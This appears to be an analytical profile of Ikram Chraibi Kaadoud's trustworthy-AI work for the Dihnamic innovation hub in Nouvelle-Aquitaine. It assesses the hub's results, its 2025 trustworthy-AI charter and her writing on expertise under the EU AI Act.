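Dihnamic has 13 partners, including its coordinator, the regional development agency ADI Nouvelle-Aquitaine. Three are research bodies (Inria, the atomic energy commission CEA and the aerospace laboratory ONERA) and two are engineering schools. The rest are technical centres and industry networks. One of these networks, Aerospace Valley, gives the project's cost as €5.38 million and its term as November 2022 to October 2025. The EU's Digital Europe programme pays half, according to L'Europe en Nouvelle-Aquitaine's *Fiche programme Europe Numérique* (2023), and the region also contributes.

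Dihnamic officially launched in March 2023. In its press release, *Lancement du Projet Dihnamic* (2023), the agency ADI Nouvelle-Aquitaine promised 28 services for small and mid-sized manufacturers, including diagnosis, training, trials and help with finding money. The services covered AI, robotics, connected devices and digital twins (computer models that mirror a real machine or process). The agency also promised to pay particular attention to ethics and trustworthy AI, six months before Chraibi Kaadoud arrived.

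The European Commission lists the hub's targets as 116 manufacturers, 8 public authorities and 600 services in three years, plus €2 million in extra investment for the companies. The fullest published results, in ADI Nouvelle-Aquitaine's *Rapport d'activité 2025* (2026), are totals of 79 companies and authorities, 207 services and seven webinars. It is unclear whether these totals cover all three years or only 2025.

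If these figures cover all three years, the hub reached about 64% of the organisations it aimed for and delivered about a third of the services. An earlier figure from Aerospace Valley, 66 services to eight companies over 18 months, fits this slower pace. If the 207 services belong to 2025 alone, the hub did better, but it would still have needed to deliver more than 300 others in the months that neither figure covers. Either way, it probably missed the target. However, ADI counts trials, training and help with funding, and may leave out other services such as introductions to partners.

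These figures measure activity. They don't show how many companies went on to use AI, or whether those that did used it more responsibly.

### Her role, and whether she still holds it

The Commission's page lists Chraibi Kaadoud as the contact for Inria, one of the 13 partners. On Malt she writes that she coordinated all 13 on trustworthy AI. The two descriptions are compatible, since she could lead this work across the partners while ADI ran the whole hub. She also led a panel of experts, developed consulting and prototyping services for small manufacturers, and organised webinars and training. She lists three publications, the charter and a three-day training course among her main results.

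In October 2025, the last month for which her activities are listed, she organised a "month of trustworthy AI" that included a three-day workshop. It also included an afternoon on the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on AI, held on 13 October by the Trustworthy AI Chair, a Bordeaux research and teaching programme with corporate sponsors. LaBRI's *AI Act Afternoon by the Trustworthy AI Chair* (2025) advertised the afternoon as a mix of explanation, theory and practical experience.

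The hub's funded term also ended in October 2025, which makes it more likely that her Inria post ended then. The Commission's page still lists her as Inria's contact, though it may be out of date, and she lists no later employer on Malt. Even so, she probably no longer holds the post.

It is less clear what happened to the hub. In its annual report, published in April 2026, ADI Nouvelle-Aquitaine presents Dihnamic as a highlight of 2025 but describes no second phase or renewed EU funding.

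### Who wrote the charter

In April 2025 the hub published the *Charte IA digne de confiance*, the text mentioned earlier, as a guide for companies and public authorities planning AI projects. The published booklet lists the hub as author. Its introduction, written on behalf of the partners, ends with Chraibi Kaadoud's job title, trustworthy AI manager at Inria, but no name. The archived version lists Chraibi Kaadoud and Alexandre as authors, along with Michèle Barbier, who coordinates European projects at Inria and advises the European Commission on ethics.

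She helped write the charter and was willing to sign it, but it is an institutional text. It doesn't show which recommendations she proposed, or whether she would have worded them differently on her own.

A panel of seven experts advised on the charter. Four were from Inria, including Alexandre, who had worked with her since her thesis, and Claude Kirchner, who chairs France's national advisory committee on digital ethics. Only one member worked for a company, Thales Avionics, and none came from the small manufacturers that the hub mainly serves. The hub also drew on exchanges with more than 200 companies and other partners, but the charter doesn't describe what they asked for or what changed as a result.

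The authors treat trust as a property that emerges from a system in its setting, including the trade, the application and the level of risk. A hypothetical camera system that looks for scratches on metal parts may be trustworthy if an inspector rechecks every part it rejects, but the same model may be untrustworthy if it decides alone whether a brake component is safe. The authors conclude that technical methods are not enough and that a company should think about trust from the first stages of a project.

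### What the charter recommends

The charter has eight recommendations. Seven match the requirements in the ethics guidelines that the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI published in 2019. The eighth is human dignity, which the guidelines already treated as one of the fundamental rights behind their requirements. The hub's main contribution is the 37 practical steps listed under the recommendations.

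Under the principle of human control, a person must be able to decide against using an AI system if it doesn't meet ethical or safety conditions. The company first establishes what the system will do, how much it will delegate to it and when a person will check the work. It sets up one process for detecting, reporting and correcting failures and another for taking back control. Staff also need emergency access to correct the system, monitor it and report to users.

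These steps are useful because the company has to decide on them before something goes wrong. But a human checkpoint works only if the reviewer has the time and knowledge to disagree with the system, and the hub doesn't suggest how to test whether they do.

On transparency, the company keeps an up-to-date record of the model's design, performance, results and limits. It prepares simplified diagrams and uses visual tools to show which criteria mattered most. If a more accurate model is harder to understand, the company documents how it weighed accuracy against explainability.

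Two other steps under this heading are close to Chraibi Kaadoud's research. The first is to adapt explanations to their audience's needs and check regularly whether people find them acceptable and intelligible. Her 2022 definition of explainability also began with the audience, and she had used a questionnaire to test her power-station diagrams on employees with different backgrounds. Like the questionnaire, this step doesn't check whether the explanation is faithful to the model.

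The second is to compare the system's operations with the reasoning of a person doing the same task. This can expose a shortcut, such as a model identifying defective parts by the label on their box. But if the company's best inspector, like the experts in her thesis, can't state the rules behind the work, the comparison may rely on an explanation that doesn't match how the inspector actually decides. Even if the explanation is accurate, a system can work well using a different method.

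The company defines the responsibilities of everyone involved, including the designer, developer, supplier, hosting company, subcontractors and end user. It appoints a "model owner" for each system in use and trains staff in subjects such as cybersecurity, explainability and energy-efficient computing. Naming an owner stops departments from neglecting a problem because each assumes another will handle it. In a small company, though, the owner may be responsible for a model that an outside supplier built and can change without notice. The owner would then have little control over the model unless the supplier's contract provided it.

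The steps under the other five headings include:

| Recommendation | Examples of steps |
|---|---|
| Robustness and security | Define how much error is tolerable; set thresholds that show when the system has reached its limits |
| Privacy and data governance | Obtain consent for the use of personal data; trace data from collection to use |
| Non-discrimination, fairness and diversity | Look for statistical bias in the data; make teams aware of their own cognitive biases |
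| Social and environmental well-being | Reduce risks to users' mental health; measure carbon emissions |
| Dignity | Assess the system against fundamental rights; obtain employees' consent to automation and its purpose |

The step on cognitive biases recalls the studies of AI designers that Chraibi Kaadoud co-wrote in Brest. The step on employees' consent is hard to carry out because an employee whose manager has already bought the system may not feel free to refuse. The hub also doesn't explain what should happen if someone refuses.

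### How far the charter can help a company

One of the robustness steps can't be carried out as written. The hub tells companies to test and monitor a system throughout its life to make sure that the risk of drift is "impossible". Drift is a change in a system's behaviour or accuracy over time, often because new data no longer resemble the data it learned from. An inspection camera might drift when a factory changes its lighting or its steel supplier. Frequent tests can detect drift early, but they can't rule it out, because they cover only the conditions that someone thought to try. The thresholds in the same list are a better approach, since they are designed for a system that will sometimes fail and define when people should take over.

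The charter is also voluntary. A company can adopt it without an outside audit, and one of the fairness steps is to assess its own compliance and publish the result. Publication creates some pressure to be honest, but a company that assesses itself poorly may not notice its mistakes. The hub's partners supplement the recommendations with advice, training and prototypes, which is probably more useful to a small manufacturer than the text alone.

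Such a manufacturer may not know where to begin, because the 37 steps have no order of priority. The authors link trust to the level of risk in their introduction but don't sort the steps by risk. A company that uses AI to schedule machine maintenance gets the same list as one that uses it to screen job applicants. The AI Act treats these uses very differently and classes applicant screening as high-risk. The authors want to close the gap between the regulation and the realities of manufacturing, but in their detailed recommendations they don't say which steps the Act makes compulsory.

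The Act as adopted in 2024 set August 2026 as the start date for most duties on high-risk systems, and August 2027 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. In November 2025, after the charter appeared, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so companies need to check which dates currently apply.

### Expertise after the AI Act

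Chraibi Kaadoud wrote more directly about the effect on people in a 2025 paper with Chrystelle Chardron of Bordeaux INP. The paper was apparently also a talk, since RISC, a French information service for cognitive science, lists Chardron as a speaker under the same title. Chraibi Kaadoud and Chardron describe the AI Act as the successor to many voluntary statements on ethical AI, such as those of the OECD and UNESCO. The Act turns some of their ambitions into binding rules.

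They argue that this changes what it means to be an expert inside an organisation. The paper compares the positions on AI of the groups distinguished in its abstract, which are data scientists, engineers who know the trade, machine operators and people responsible for regulation. A company may have to reconcile an automated recommendation with an operator's judgement, or a legal requirement with the way the trade actually works. They therefore see trust as a matter for the whole organisation. Similarly, according to the abstract of the archived charter, companies adopting AI have to deal with training, working habits and internal resistance as well as technical problems.

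The abstract of the 2025 paper ends with a worry that an emerging "artificial expertise" seems to supplant human expertise. The word "seems" is important because the evidence comes from the hub's experience with companies and local authorities, and the abstract gives no figures on how often AI displaced an expert's judgement or whether the results were worse.

If new employees consult an AI system instead of learning from an experienced colleague, a company could plausibly end up with fewer people who can tell when the system is wrong. It could still have every checkpoint that the charter recommends, but the people at those checkpoints would have little basis for overruling the system.

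This also complicates the purpose of her thesis. A readable automaton of experts' unspoken rules could help an apprentice learn the trade, but a company might also use it to do without the apprentice. Which of these happens depends largely on what the employer wants.

### Writing and speaking for the public

Chraibi Kaadoud also explains computing to people outside the field. IPIE describes her as an author and editor at Binaire, a French blog about computing attached to the website of the newspaper *Le Monde*. She is an ambassador for Women Techmakers, Google's programme for women in technology. According to the biography, she wants "more inclusive and ethical computing" and aims to make science and technical fields accessible so that everyone can play an active part in their own digital environment. The panel's listing does not mention a particular role or any work she has done for the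 panel.

Her work for the blog Binaire includes *Intelligence artificielle en médecine* (2022), an interview with the orthodontist Masrour Makaremi that she presented with Thierry Viéville and Pascal Guitton. Makaremi was then also finishing a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience at Bordeaux. The interview presents his opinions on a subject close to her own.

Makaremi argues that AI should extend what a doctor can do, and that its designers need to understand how doctors think. He gives the example of a strong chess player, who can read a board in seconds, partly by recognising positions from memory, but may play more slowly or worse from a written list of where the pieces are. A medical system could likewise give a doctor the right information in a form that makes it harder to use. He proposes involving doctors from the start and throughout development, and had set up a small AI research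 team inside his own clinic.

He also values interpretability for an unusual reason, which is that it can lead to new medical knowledge. He sees explainability as a way to check that a system behaves properly. His example of interpretability is a heat map drawn from 1,500 X-rays of patients whose lower jaw sits too far back, which he uses to study how the position of the jaw relates to the rest of the skull. Chraibi Kaadoud's definition of interpretability does not require discovery, although in her thesis she had a similar aim for the know-how of electrical engineers. The map can suggest where to look, but researchers would still need to confirm any new relationship by measuring the skulls, since the network may have relied on something with no medical meaning.

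The interview appeared nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and doesn't cover generative AI. The charter's introduction mentions hallucinations (false statements that an AI system presents as fact), disinformation and malicious manipulation, but none of its eight recommendations deals specifically with generative models. The charter covers possible harm to society and democracy, but not whether very capable AI systems could escape human control or cause a catastrophe. The hub's task was to advise manufacturers and local authorities in one French region, so this omission is weak evidence of what Chraibi Kaadoud thinks about such risks.
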